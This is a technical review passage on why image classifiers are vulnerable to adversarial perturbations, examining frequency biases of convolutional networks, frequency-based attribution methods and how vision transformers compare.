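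The theorem that Ortega Caro and colleagues offer for their argument has two problems. It covers the stacked filters but leaves out the final fully connected layer, which can undo their effect. As Jagadeesan and colleagues point out, even a network with one-pixel filters can represent every linear classifier. The 2020 proof also assumes that a stack's share of low-frequency energy is at most the product of the individual filters' shares, which is false for averaging filters. A single 3-pixel average has 93% of its energy at or below eight cycles, so under this assumption a stack of three would have at most 81%, but it actually has 99.9%. The case for a high-frequency bias therefore rests on experiments with trained networks.

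### Spectra of trained networks

Caro and colleagues trained small networks on five datasets and found the frequency below which half of the energy of $\hat\beta$ lies. For non-linear networks, they used the gradient of the output with respect to the image in place of $\beta$. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the SVHN house numbers, this halfway frequency was higher for small filters than for full-width ones. On greyscale CIFAR-10, the share of energy at high frequencies fell as they widened the filters from 3 to 32 pixels, and the effect was stronger with three hidden layers than with one.

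These experiments change the architecture and keep the data fixed, so they are good evidence that filter size matters. A further comparison used locally connected networks, in which each unit also sees only a small patch but every position has its own weights. These networks had much less energy at high frequencies than convolutional networks with the same filter size, so the bias seems to require both small filters and the sharing of one filter across all positions. The uncertainty principle applies equally to both kinds of network, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

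The perturbations showed the same pattern as the weights, but the match within each network was loose. Rank correlations between the weight and perturbation spectra ranged from 0.24 to 0.50 in the 2020 version. Changing the architecture moved the perturbations to other frequencies but did not make the networks robust. PGD at 8/255 fooled all of these small CIFAR-10 networks on every picture, whatever their filter size, including the fully connected and full-width ones.

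### Hiding a signal in the pictures

To test what networks learn most readily, the team added a class-specific pattern to every CIFAR-10 training and test picture. They made each class's pattern by drawing random Fourier coefficients and keeping only those in a chosen ring of frequencies. A network that learns these patterns can classify almost perfectly without recognising any objects. The high-frequency ring ran from 80% to 90% of the maximum frequency.

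The table shows test accuracy for linear networks with three hidden layers. The figures for the fully connected network come from the 2020 version, which reports only a rounded accuracy for that network without a signal.

| Network | No signal | Low-frequency signal | Medium-frequency signal | High-frequency signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, small filters | 42.5% | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
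| Locally connected | 42.2% | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Fully connected | 41% | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| Convolutional, full-width filters | 40.1% | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |

This is a clear demonstration of implicit bias. All four networks compute linear functions of the picture, and one of them learned a function that finds the high-frequency signal. The fully connected and full-width networks could have represented the same function, but training barely changed their original accuracy. Depth also mattered, since the network with small filters reached only 53.6% on the high-frequency signal when it had one hidden layer.

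The experiment doesn't show that small filters are biased towards high frequencies over low ones. The team made the high-frequency signal 1,000 times weaker than the low-frequency one, and 100 times weaker than the medium one, because fine detail in photographs has a smaller amplitude. Accuracies in different columns are therefore not directly comparable. Small filters also gave a large advantage in the medium band, which suggests a general ability to pick up faint signals confined to one band.

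An earlier form of the test spread the signal over a random tenth of all frequencies and included non-linear networks. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 54.9% for a fully connected network, from 52.4% to 87.2% for one with full-width filters, and from 56.7% to 97.8% for one with small filters. Ortega Caro and colleagues take this as a sign that the preference for sparse spectra extends to non-linear networks. The large gain for full-width filters fits that reading. But in theory, full-width filters should have a stronger preference for sparsity than small filters, so something else must explain why small filters did even better.

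The dataset also has to contain useful information at high frequencies. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Ortega Caro and colleagues found no difference between the architectures, which they attribute to a lack of useful fine detail. In the 2024 version, Fashion-MNIST also behaved differently from the three datasets of colour photographs, although the abstract describes the bias as independent of the dataset. The results better support the explanation that both matter: the data determine which frequencies carry useful evidence, and the architecture affects how easily training finds it. This also fits Maiya and colleagues' finding that the spectra of attacks differ between datasets.

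### Don't networks learn low frequencies first?

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, showed that networks learn low-frequency functions faster than high-frequency ones. "Frequency" here describes how quickly the network's output changes as the whole input changes, rather than how quickly brightness varies across a picture. This finding, known as spectral bias, therefore does not necessarily contradict a bias towards high frequencies in images.

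Two simple functions of a picture show the difference between the two meanings of "frequency". The first measures the strength of a one-pixel checkerboard. It depends only on the highest spatial frequency, but its output rises steadily as the checkerboard gets stronger, so it is a low-frequency function. The second multiplies the picture's average brightness by 1,000 and returns the sine. It depends only on spatial frequency zero, but tiny changes in brightness make its output swing up and down, so it is a high-frequency function. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that researchers often confuse the two meanings.

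Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, devised a test that can vary both. During training on CIFAR-10, they moved part of each label's probability from the correct class to the others. The amount depended on the picture $x$:

$$S(x)=a\big(1+\sin(2\pi f\langle x,v\rangle)\big).$$

Here $a$ sets the strength of the label noise, $f$ is the frequency of the function, and $v$ is a pattern whose spatial frequency the researchers chose. They could then see when a network began to fit this artificial wave.

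In a version where the wave depended only on the l2 norm of the picture, networks learned slow waves almost at once, faster waves later, and the fastest not at all in 250 passes through the data. This confirms spectral bias in practical image classifiers. Across different patterns $v$, networks most readily learned functions of the low spatial frequencies that are common in photographs. The frequency of the wave and the spatial frequency of the picture are distinct, but networks trained on photographs tend to learn low frequencies first in both senses.

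A linear model suggests why training would favour some spatial frequencies over others. Suppose the waves in the training pictures are uncorrelated, and gradient descent minimises the squared error from starting weights of zero. If a wave has variance $\sigma^2$ across the pictures, its weight reaches a fraction $1-e^{-\sigma^2t}$ of its final value after training time $t$. A fine wave with a sixteenth of the amplitude of a broad one has 1/256 of the variance, so the model takes 256 times as long to learn it. The model would learn fine waves first if the pictures had more amplitude at high frequencies than at low ones.

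A network can learn low frequencies first and still become vulnerable at high frequencies later. Ortega Caro and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 at several points during training on CIFAR-10. Early perturbations were large and mostly low-frequency, while later ones were smaller and contained more high frequencies. By the end, the network had presumably learned to use fine detail that raises its accuracy but also makes it vulnerable to small perturbations.

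The optimiser can affect how sensitive a model is to frequencies the task doesn't need. In the linear model, plain gradient descent never changes the weight of a wave that is absent from the data, so an attacker can use that wave if its starting weight isn't zero. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023) reports that ordinary datasets contain frequencies whose removal hardly affects accuracy, and that networks trained with different optimisers differed greatly in their robustness to perturbations at those frequencies. Such a weakness involves no predictive pattern in the data, so it would count as a bug rather than a non-robust feature.

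### How far the linear results reach

The theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues assumes two linearly separable classes, a single output, full-width filters that wrap around the edges of the image, and only linear operations. It also assumes that the loss goes to zero and that the weights settle into a fixed direction. Yun and colleagues removed some of these convergence assumptions, but not the restriction to linear networks. Gunasekar and colleagues expect practical networks to have a related bias, but not exactly the same one.

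The theorem doesn't strictly apply even to the linear networks in the hidden-signal experiment. Without the signal, these networks classified only about 41% of test pictures correctly, so they were probably far from separating the ten classes in their training pictures. They also trained for a limited time, while the theorem describes the limit of endless training. Limited training time can matter even in tiny problems. When Yun and colleagues trained linear classifiers on two data points for two million steps, the loss fell to about 0.00001, but the solution still depended on the starting weights.

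Later theory addresses robustness more directly. *Feature Averaging* (2024) identifies an implicit bias of gradient descent that leads to non-robust networks, and *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) also studies why gradient-based training produces them. If training favours non-robust solutions, a network may be vulnerable even when a robust solution fits the data equally well.

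## Which attribution methods can locate the signals?

The frequencies a network uses depend on its data, architecture and training, so we have to measure which ones mattered for a particular picture. An attribution method scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. The most familiar kind produces a saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture. In the simplest version, each pixel's value is the size of the gradient there, meaning how fast the score for a class changes as that pixel changes.

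A saliency map shows where a network is sensitive, but not whether it responds to coarse shapes or fine texture there. Suppose two models each read a row of four pixels. One has weights 1, 1, 1, 1 and responds only to overall brightness, while the other has weights 1, −1, 1, −1 and responds only to the finest alternating pattern. The size of the gradient is 1 at every pixel in both models, so their heat maps are identical. But the gradients differ in sign, so a frequency transform of the signed gradients can distinguish the models.

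### From pixels to frequencies by the chain rule

Let $z$ be the list of a picture's frequency coefficients and $A$ the inverse transform, so that $x=Az$. The network's output is then a function of the coefficients, $f(Az)$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}=A^{\top}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}.$$

The waves of the cosine transform have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another, so $A^\top$ equals $A^{-1}$, the forward transform. Transforming the ordinary pixel gradient therefore gives the gradient for every frequency. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) calls this the basis trick and proves that it works for exactly those transforms that preserve lengths and angles, which include a suitably scaled Fourier transform. The transformed gradient has all its energy at zero cycles for the first model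 above and at two cycles for the second.

A large gradient at some frequency doesn't mean that the frequency contributed much to the decision. For example, suppose a model's output is the brightness coefficient plus ten times the coefficient of the alternating wave. For a row of pixels with values 0.51, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.49, these coefficients are 1 and 0.02, so the output is 1.2. The wave contributes only 0.2 of that and brightness contributes 1, even though the gradient for the wave is ten times larger.

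| | Overall brightness | Alternating wave |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient in the picture | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Gradient | 1 | 10 |
| Fall in output if deleted | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Fall in output after an l2 attack of 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Deleting the alternating wave removes a sixth of the output, while a small attack on it removes five sixths because it pushes the wave's coefficient past zero, from 0.02 to −0.08. Methods that use the raw gradient therefore measure what an attacker could exploit, whereas deleting frequencies shows what the network relied on.

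Krishnamachari and colleagues built a gradient measure, which they call Fourier sensitivity. They average the gradient of the loss over the colour channels, transform it to get $F(u,v)$, and compute the share of its energy at each distance $k$ from frequency zero:

$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|F(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1}|F(u,v)|^2}.$$

On average across 1,000 pictures per dataset, ResNet-50 networks with standard training were most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and to low frequencies on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. On ImageNet, they were sensitive to a broad range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle. Adversarial training moved the sensitivity to low frequencies on all three datasets. Because $P_k$ is a share, it doesn't show how sensitive a network is overall. Averaging the colour channels also hides patterns that raise one colour while lowering another.

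To check the measure, Krishnamachari and colleagues added single waves to the test images, as in the Fourier heat map. The networks made the most errors when the waves had roughly the frequencies the measure had identified, medium to high on CIFAR-10 and low to medium on SVHN. The spectra of PGD perturbations also matched the measure closely, as expected, because PGD follows the gradient.

The team then penalised networks during training for sensitivity outside a chosen frequency band, to test whether they rely on the frequencies they are sensitive to. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 images after low-pass filters of decreasing radius.

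| Sensitivity encouraged in training | Unfiltered | Radius 11 | Radius 7 | Radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 94.9% | 78.1% | 24.9% | 18.6% |
| Low frequencies | 87.1% | 86.2% | 84.4% | 78.3% |
| High frequencies | 93.5% | 76.4% | 34.5% | 25.1% |

The network trained to be sensitive to low frequencies still worked without the high ones, as expected. The network trained to be sensitive to high frequencies should have done worse than the standard network without them, but it did slightly better under the two tighter filters. The standard network already favoured high frequencies, so the training penalty may have had little effect. Even so, a network's sensitivity to certain frequencies is only a rough guide to how much it relies on them.

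### Deleting frequencies and learning masks

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, measured reliance directly with a method called Occluded Frequency. It removes one frequency $i$ from a picture, rebuilds the picture, and records how far the score $f_c$ for class $c$ falls:

$$O_i=f_c(x)-f_c(x\ \text{without frequency}\ i).$$

They chose deletion over gradients because tiny changes to a picture can produce contradictory gradient maps. On CIFAR-10, the lowest frequency had the highest score in every ResNet they tested. Middle and high frequencies also had substantial scores in the standard network, but their scores were mostly near zero in adversarially trained networks. In the one picture they show in detail, removing the highest-scoring frequencies causes a change that a person can hardly see.

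Occluded Frequency scores each frequency by the effect of deleting it, so it has no separate test of faithfulness (whether the scores match what drives the output). It can also miss duplicated evidence, because if two frequencies each identify a ship, deleting only one may barely change the output.

The paper also offers a flawed proof that attackers should prefer high frequencies. It shows that the sum of all pixel changes is at least as large as the change at frequency zero, but the same inequality holds for every Fourier frequency because each wave has size 1 at every pixel. The inequality therefore gives an attacker no reason to avoid low frequencies.

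A learned mask can deal with duplicated evidence, because it selects many frequencies together. Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, multiply each frequency of a picture by an adjustable number, transform back to get $x_M$, and find the mask $M$ that minimises

$$e^{\left[L(f(x_M),\,y)-L(f(x),\,y)\right]^2}+\lambda\|M\|_1 .$$

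The first term keeps the loss at its original value and the second pushes the mask's entries towards zero, so the mask should keep only the frequencies the network needs. The team used a VGG11 network and greyscale pictures from five ImageNet classes. A mask for a single picture kept very few frequencies. The filtered pictures looked like textures in which people could not recognise the object, yet the network still classified them correctly. When the team kept only the frequencies that the mask had removed, people could recognise the object, but the network's accuracy fell by about 45%.

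The masks may create evidence for a class, much as an attack does, rather than only select evidence already in the picture. Each mask has one adjustable number for every frequency, and its training uses both the correct label and the network's gradients. The team found that a linear classifier could predict a picture's class from its mask alone, and that masks made from the original pictures restored accuracy on attacked versions. Both findings would also be expected if the mask itself encoded the class. Applying the mask from a picture of a horse to a picture of a ship would help test this. If the network then classified the ship as a horse, the evidence would be coming from the mask.

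### What a model needs and what an attack changes

*Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias* (Basile, Karantzas and colleagues, 2023) used similar masks to compare ordinary decisions with attacks. An essential-frequency map keeps the frequencies needed for the network to classify a clean picture correctly, while an adversarial-frequency map keeps those needed for the attacked version to stay misclassified.

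The two maps were related. On CIFAR-10, their average cosine similarity was just under 0.5, although it varied widely between pictures. A second measure, which can detect non-linear relationships, tests whether the two sets of maps can be described with fewer variables together than separately. It gave correlations of 0.60 to 0.66 on CIFAR-10, and 0.56 to 0.63 for a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A PGD attack of only 1/255 gave much the same correlation as one of 8/255.

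We would expect this correlation if attacks alter the evidence that a network uses. However, both maps come from nearly the same picture, and that picture's spectrum could make them alike. A useful control would compare one network's essential map with an unrelated network's adversarial map for the same picture.

The team also trained one map for each class, both to preserve correct predictions and to undo attacks that made the network predict that class. The network's first prediction determines which map is used to filter the image, and the network then classifies the filtered image. FMN and DeepFool are attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction.

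| CIFAR-10 test pictures | No map | Maps trained on FMN | Maps trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92% | 83% | 74% |
| Attacked with FMN | 4% | 78% | 72% |
| Attacked with PGD | 0% | 43% | 54% |
| Attacked with DeepFool | 0% | 77% | 71% |

The FMN and DeepFool images lie close to the decision boundary, which may be why they were easier to correct than the PGD images. None of the attacks took the maps into account. Basile and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the maps could bypass them, and don't present the maps as a complete defence.

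### Keeping both place and scale

A Fourier wave extends across the whole picture, so a score for it can't show whether the network looked at an animal's ear or at the grass. A wavelet is a short wave that covers only a small region. The simplest wavelet transform turns a row of four pixels $a,b,c,d$ into

$$\frac{a+b+c+d}{2},\qquad \frac{a+b-c-d}{2},\qquad \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2},\qquad \frac{c-d}{\sqrt2}.$$

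The first wavelet coefficient gives the overall brightness, the second compares the two halves, and the last two measure fine detail on the left and on the right. For a model with weights 1, −1, 0, 0, the wavelet gradient is zero except for fine detail on the left. Its Fourier gradient spreads over the frequencies of one and two cycles, and finding the location also requires working through the phases. In two dimensions, wavelets also separate horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail.

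*Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision* (Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Wavelet Scale Attribution Method (WCAM), which needs only the network's outputs.

1. Compute the wavelet transform of the picture and divide it into a 28 by 28 grid of regions.
2. Weaken the regions by different amounts with many masks, and rebuild a picture from each result.
3. Run the network on all these pictures.
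4. Score each region by the share of the variation in the output that it causes, alone or in combination with other regions. This share is called a total Sobol index.

For a picture of a fox, WCAM gave high scores to the ear at two scales, 1 to 2 pixels (the fur) and 2 to 4 pixels (the outline). The hind leg mattered only at 4 to 8 pixels (its overall shape). A pixel map marked both the ear and the leg but could not show that they mattered at different scales.

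The team tested WCAM by removing random sets of features and correlating the drop in the output with the removed features' total attribution score, a measure called μ-fidelity. On 100 ImageNet pictures, WCAM's correlations for four networks were weak, between 0.105 and 0.197, though they were the highest of the methods compared on three of the networks. When the team summed the attribution scores across scales to make an ordinary pixel map, the correlations fell to between −0.037 and 0.020, so WCAM's advantage came from the information about scale.

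The later Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM), from Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, replaces the masks with the chain rule. Its best version for images adds up gradients along a path from a baseline $z_0$, such as a blank input, to the picture's wavelet coefficients $z$:

$$(z-z_0)\cdot\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(\mathcal W^{-1}(z_0+\alpha(z-z_0))\big)}{\partial z}\,d\alpha ,$$

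where $\mathcal W^{-1}$ is the inverse wavelet transform. This is Integrated Gradients, an existing method for pixels, applied to wavelets. The scores add up to the difference between the output for the picture and the output for the baseline. Since the path is the same in pixels and in wavelets, changing the representation only divides that total differently.

Insertion and deletion scores tested WAM's faithfulness. Insertion adds features to a blank input in order of importance and records how quickly the network becomes confident, so a higher score is better. Deletion removes features from the image in the same order, and a lower score is better. For an EfficientNet on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, WAM scored 0.447 for insertion and 0.049 for deletion. A plain saliency map scored 0.148 and 0.140. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from one of a network's last layers, scored 0.364 and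 0.303.

Both wavelet methods also showed that adversarially trained networks rely more on coarse scales than standard networks do. This matches the Fourier results, but the agreement is between averages, so it can't show that the explanation of any single image is correct.

### Are 4% of the frequencies enough?

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models*, report that a vision transformer needs only 4% of Fourier features to classify 80% of ImageNet pictures. Their method, Fast Fourier Correlation, adjusts a picture by a few steps of gradient descent to lower the network's loss, and then compares the two spectra. If a Fourier component changes from $F_k$ to $F_k+\Delta_k$, its score is

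$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Re}\big(F_k\,\overline{(F_k+\Delta_k)}\big)}{|F_k|}-|F_k| \;=\; |F_k|+\frac{2\,\mathrm{Re}\big(F_k\,\overline{\Delta_k}\big)}{|F_k|}.$$

The left side is the paper's formula, and multiplying it out gives the right side. The score is the wave's amplitude in the picture plus a term for how much the adjustment strengthened the wave. Only the second term depends on the network.

The vision transformer's answer stayed the same for 80% of the pictures when only the 4% of components with the highest scores were kept (about 6,000 of 150,528). A ResNet-50 needed 15% of the components to reach the same rate. The test compared each answer with the network's original answer, which could be wrong, although the paper's summary describes these pictures as correctly classified.

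A small share of a photograph's Fourier components can also contain most of the image, because a few low-frequency components hold most of its energy. Liu and colleagues ranked the components of CIFAR-10 images in several ways. For each ranking, they measured how much more damage resulted from removing the top-ranked components first than from removing the bottom-ranked ones first.

| Ranking | ResNet-18 | VGG16 |
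|---|---|---|
| Fast Fourier Correlation | 6.59 | 6.76 |
| Amplitude in the picture alone | 6.34 | 6.26 |
| Best pixel method (Full-Grad) | 2.87 | 3.00 |

Ranking by amplitude ignores the network, yet scores almost as well as the full method and far better than any pixel method. Most of the advantage over pixels must therefore come from how Fourier components summarise photographs. The full method also beat the amplitude ranking on ImageNet, but when the team tried to correct misclassified pictures by removing at most 0.1% of their components, the two rankings did about equally well. Liu and colleagues' 4% figure is better evidence that photographs can be compressed than that the network uses only a few signals.

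The team argues that deletion is more reliable for frequencies than for pixels, because a deleted pixel still has a colour, such as black, while a wave with zero power is absent. Mathematically, the difference is smaller, since pixel values and wave amplitudes are both coordinates of the same picture and either can be zero. Whether the resulting image resembles the network's training data matters more. Photographs don't normally lack 96% of their frequencies or contain thousands of scattered black pixels.

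In every deletion test, a drop in confidence may mean that the missing part was important, or only that the picture now looks strange. Jo and Bengio's standard network made twice as many errors when a random tenth of the frequencies was removed from the pictures. Retraining the network on pictures with the same parts missing removes the strangeness, but the test then shows what information is left for a new network, not what the original one used.

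### Is high-frequency saliency an artefact?

Saliency maps from gradients usually look noisy, with much of their energy at high frequencies. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) regard the high-frequency content as an artefact and remove it with a low-pass filter called FORGrad. They chose the filter's cut-off separately for each network and attribution method, to maximise the insertion score minus the deletion score on 1,280 ImageNet pictures, and then tested the filter on other pictures. The table shows results for a ResNet-50. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture, and VarGrad takes the gradient's variance over those copies.

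| Method | Insertion minus deletion | After filtering | μ-fidelity | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Filtering brought the scores of three of these methods much closer to the 0.41 scored by RISE, a slower method that covers random parts of the picture. VarGrad had little to gain. But the filter was tuned to improve this score, which may favour smooth maps in any case, because deleting one connected patch can remove a whole object, while deleting the same number of scattered pixels leaves enough of it to recognise. Muzellec and colleagues found that μ-fidelity has the opposite bias, since random maps score higher on it when they contain more high frequencies. Neither metric can show whether the filtered content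 was noise.

The team traced much of the high-frequency content to max-pooling, which shrinks a layer by keeping only the largest value in each small group. Suppose a row of four values forms two pairs, and the first value in each pair is the larger. If the output is the sum of the two maxima, its gradient is 1, 0, 1, 0. This is a uniform 0.5 plus an alternating pattern of +0.5 and −0.5, the highest frequency the row can hold. Averaging each pair instead gives a gradient of 0.5 everywhere. In their experiments, the high-frequency content jumped at each max-pooling step, even in an untrained network, and replacing max-pooling with averaging reduced it.

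The pattern comes from the architecture, but the gradient is correct. In the example, adding $c,-c,c,-c$ to the row raises the output by $2c$, the same amount as adding $c$ to all four values. An attacker can use that sensitivity whether or not it reflects anything in the data.

Muzellec and colleagues also tested how well the gradient predicts the effect of changing an image. Removing the gradient's high frequencies made the predictions only slightly worse, and they conclude that these frequencies carry no information. That may be true for the changes they tried, but an attacker looks for the changes where these frequencies matter most.

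Pooling can't explain all of the high-frequency content either. When Krishnamachari and colleagues used a ResNet-50 for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, its gradients were mostly high-frequency on CIFAR-10 and low-frequency on SVHN. Adversarial training, which leaves the pooling in place, also moved the gradients to low frequencies. So at least on CIFAR-10, much of the high-frequency content depends on what the network has learned, and the errors under single waves show that this content affects the output.

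Whether it also predicts the label is a separate matter, which the fixed-rule experiment of Ilyas and colleagues could test with a few changes.

1. Take a standard network and run PGD with an l2 budget, using only the part of the gradient that FORGrad would remove.
2. If this hardly ever changes the network's answer, the removed content has little practical effect and "artefact" is a fair description.
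3. If it does work, give each attacked picture the label of the next class in the list, as the attack's target, and train a new network on these pictures.
4. Test the new network on unaltered photographs. If it gives the true class more often than chance, the removed content included non-robust features. If it only learns the visible shapes, the attack exploited quirks of the first network.
5. Repeat the test with a first network that uses average pooling, to see how much the architecture contributes.

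Neither team ran this version. A positive result seems likely on CIFAR-10, where Lin and colleagues found that many pictures can be identified from fine detail alone. The result on ImageNet is harder to predict, partly because the best cut-off can be very low. In one example, it was 10 on a scale where 224 means no filtering, so the filter removed middle frequencies as well as high ones.

Smoothing a map can also change which model it explains. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over random noise $\delta$, and under mild conditions

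$$\mathbb E_\delta\big[\nabla f(x+\delta)\big]=\nabla\,\mathbb E_\delta\big[f(x+\delta)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of a blurred version of the network. If $f(t)=\sin(\omega t)$ and the noise has a standard deviation of $2/\omega$, the smoothed gradient is only about 14% of the real one. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) focuses on this kind of substitution. It attributes noisy gradients to the sharp transitions in ReLU networks, which sometimes rely on individual pixels. Methods such as Grad-CAM give smoother maps by explaining a simpler substitute for the network, and the paper defines and measures the resulting "explanation gap" for different methods.

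### Can an explanation be both faithful and readable?

Ilyas and colleagues had already objected to smoothing in 2019. They argued that methods that make explanations look sensible, such as SmoothGrad, hide features that help a standard model predict. They believed people can't understand these features, so an explanation that included them, as a faithful one must, wouldn't be readable.

The masks of Karantzas and colleagues support this most directly. If the masks only select evidence, then the evidence the network needs looks like meaningless texture, and the parts of the picture that people recognise are not enough.

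The definition of non-robust features doesn't imply that people can't understand them, and the argument is weak because it assumes this. An explanation doesn't have to be a picture. "The network is using traces of JPEG compression" describes an invisible signal, but is easy to understand and could be entirely faithful. Fragile signals may also make sense once isolated. Liu and colleagues describe a photograph of a kite that a vision transformer classified as a bustard. Removing 15 Fourier components corrected the answer, and an image made from those components resembled the yellow background common in bustard pictures. This is a single chosen example, but a person can understand it. Springer and colleagues propose that many non-robust features are small parts of recognisable things, which also suggests that people could understand some of them.

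Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. In the model with two waves, the alternating wave accounts for most of the vulnerability but only a sixth of the output. An explanation that mentioned only brightness would leave out the attacker's best target but still account for five sixths of the output. How serious the conflict is therefore depends on how much non-robust features contribute to ordinary decisions, which vulnerability to attack doesn't measure. A smoothed map would be less misleading if it came with the share of the output that the smoothing removed.

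Ilyas and colleagues propose changing the model itself by building human priors into its training. Adversarial training, one way to do this, makes gradients look more like recognisable objects. But it usually lowers accuracy, and the clearer attribution maps explain the new network rather than the standard one whose decisions were in question.

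## Do the findings hold for vision transformers?

Most of the experiments so far used convolutional networks, so some of the results may come from that design rather than from the pictures. Testing vision transformers helps check this, because they have almost no convolutions and represent each patch of the picture as a list of numbers, called a token. At the usual budgets, attacks fool them about as easily as they fool convolutional networks. A fair amount of evidence suggests that attacks on transformers use somewhat different frequencies, but there is very little evidence on whether transformers learn the same non-robust features.

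### Early claims of greater robustness

In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) attacked four transformers and four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of about 8/255. The strongest attacks reduced the accuracy of all eight to zero, and did the same to seven networks on ImageNet with perturbations of about 16/255.

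Differences appear only with much fainter attacks. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, used an l-infinity budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step. Under AutoAttack, a small vision transformer kept 48.1% accuracy on ImageNet and a ResNet-50 kept 13.2%. At ten times that budget, both were at or near zero. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, kept only 7.9% even at the smaller budget.

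Many such comparisons were uneven. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a survey, notes that early claims often compared large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. Shao, Shi and colleagues argue that pre-training doesn't explain their result, because two convolutional networks pre-trained on even larger datasets did no better than those trained on ImageNet alone. DeiT-S, a transformer trained without the extra data, also kept 48.9% accuracy under PGD at 0.001, compared with 28.2% for the ResNet-50. But each network's designers had tuned its training separately, so the training recipes still differed.

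### Filtering the perturbation

Shao, Shi and colleagues also tested which frequencies in a perturbation cause misclassification. They ran ordinary PGD, applied the cosine transform to the perturbation, kept only its low or only its high frequencies, and added the result to the image. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet at the two budgets. "B" and "L" are the base and large versions of the transformer, and 16 is the width of a patch in pixels.

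| Network | Low frequencies, 0.001 | Low frequencies, 0.01 | High frequencies, 0.001 | High frequencies, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.0% | 59.0% | 47.7% | 3.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 71.9% | 55.8% | 66.3% | 33.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | 74.9% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 47.5% |
| ViT-B/16 behind a ResNet | 83.1% | 79.0% | 62.9% | 7.3% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 69.4% | 60.0% | 56.6% | 6.7% |

(The paper's text gives 47.0% instead of 47.7% for the ResNet-50.) The transformers were much more robust than the ResNet-50 to high-frequency perturbations, but not to low-frequency ones. When the perturbation budget was raised, ViT-B/16 lost 16.1 points in the low band, almost exactly as many as the ResNet-50. ViT-L/16 lost 24.7 points in the low band, which was more than the ResNet-50 lost there and about the same as ViT-L/16's own loss in the high band.

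Comparing the two bands with each other is risky. The low band held 32 by 32 of the 224 by 224 frequencies and the high band held 36 times as many, so a perturbation with a flat spectrum would have six times the l2 norm in the high band as in the low band. Comparing networks within one band is fairer, but the team filtered each perturbation after the attack had finished, so the low-frequency columns show only the effect of whatever low-frequency content PGD happened to produce. An attack restricted to low frequencies might do far more damage.

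The fourth row comes closest to a controlled comparison. This hybrid passes the picture through a ResNet before the transformer, and it was pre-trained on the same dataset as ViT-B/16. The convolutional front end raised accuracy on clean pictures from 75.7% to 84.0%. It also made the model much more vulnerable to high-frequency perturbations and less vulnerable to low-frequency ones.

### Attack spectra point in two directions

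Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, measured the spectra of DeepFool perturbations on 1,000 ImageNet images. The perturbations' energy was spread across almost the whole spectrum for ViT-B/16, but concentrated at low frequencies for a ResNet-50 and for BiT, a convolutional network with large-scale pre-training. This is the opposite of what we would expect if transformers were vulnerable mainly at low frequencies.

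Paul and Chen take the wide spread as a sign of robustness, since an attacker apparently has to alter nearly every frequency to fool the transformer. The spread could equally mean that the transformer has weaknesses at nearly every frequency. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that fools the network, so its perturbations should have little energy at frequencies the network doesn't respond to. The ResNet-50 result agrees with Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, who found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet had their smallest margins at low frequencies.

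Paul and Chen also made Fourier heat maps by adding one wave at a time to the pictures. The median error across frequencies was 40.4% for the ResNet-50, 16.4% for BiT and 7.6% for ViT-L/16. BiT has no attention layers, yet its error is much closer to the transformer's than to the ResNet-50's, so attention can explain at most part of the difference. Paul and Chen suggest that larger pre-training datasets and wider networks may both reduce this sensitivity.

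Ortega Caro and colleagues made a better-matched comparison on CIFAR-10. They trained three transformers from scratch, with patches 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide, to accuracies of 78% to 80%, and stopped training a ResNet-18 at about 80%. PGD perturbations for all three transformers had a larger share of their energy at low frequencies than those for the ResNet-18. Stopping the ResNet early probably made the difference look smaller, because they also found that a ResNet's perturbations move to higher frequencies as training continues.

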